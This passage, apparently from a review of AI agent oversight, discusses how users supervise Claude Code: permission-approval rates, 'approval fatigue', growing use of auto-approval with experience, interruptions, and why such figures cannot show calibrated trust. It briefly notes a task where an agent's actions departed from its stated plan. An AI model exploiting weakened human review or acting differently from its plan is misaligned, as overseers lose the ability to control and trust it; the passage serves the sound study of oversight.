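Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, but people may review an agent's work differently after months of use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people who have to approve many actions gradually stop paying close attention.

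These requests are mostly for single actions, such as running a command, and Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably safe and routine. The blog post *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) suggests that users are more likely to reject whole plans than single actions. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users more often let Claude Code approve its actions automatically, but also interrupt it more often. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%.

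This might mean that experienced users' trust is better calibrated, if they have learned which actions they can ignore and when to step in. But there are other explanations. People who approve actions automatically have no requests to reject, so they have to interrupt the agent to object. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more often during complex tasks. And people who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

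Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, the company concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation and that existing models could work more independently than they do in practice. These are only the most extreme cases, however, and the median stretch remained at about 45 seconds. Anthropic sees the gradual shift towards automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. But it also cautions, in the report as reprinted by The Greek Courier in 2026, that users had to approve every action by default, so some may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, so newer users may approve actions automatically without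 having chosen to.

Interviews suggest that approvals are only a small part of how people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) identifies at least four kinds of oversight among 17 experienced developers: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who approves everything automatically may still review the finished code closely. But even experienced developers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, an assumption that fails in the currency task.

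Rates of approval and interruption can't show whether trust is calibrated, because they don't measure whether the agent was right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. One user rejects exactly those 30, while another rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of requests.

To find out which user is more typical, Anthropic would need experts to judge a random sample of approved and rejected requests without knowing what the user had decided. It would also need to ask users how much they trusted the agent in each case, since approving a request doesn't prove trust. The same method would work for plans, and Anthropic could then compare new and experienced users to see whether practice makes people better at spotting flawed plans or only quicker to approve them.
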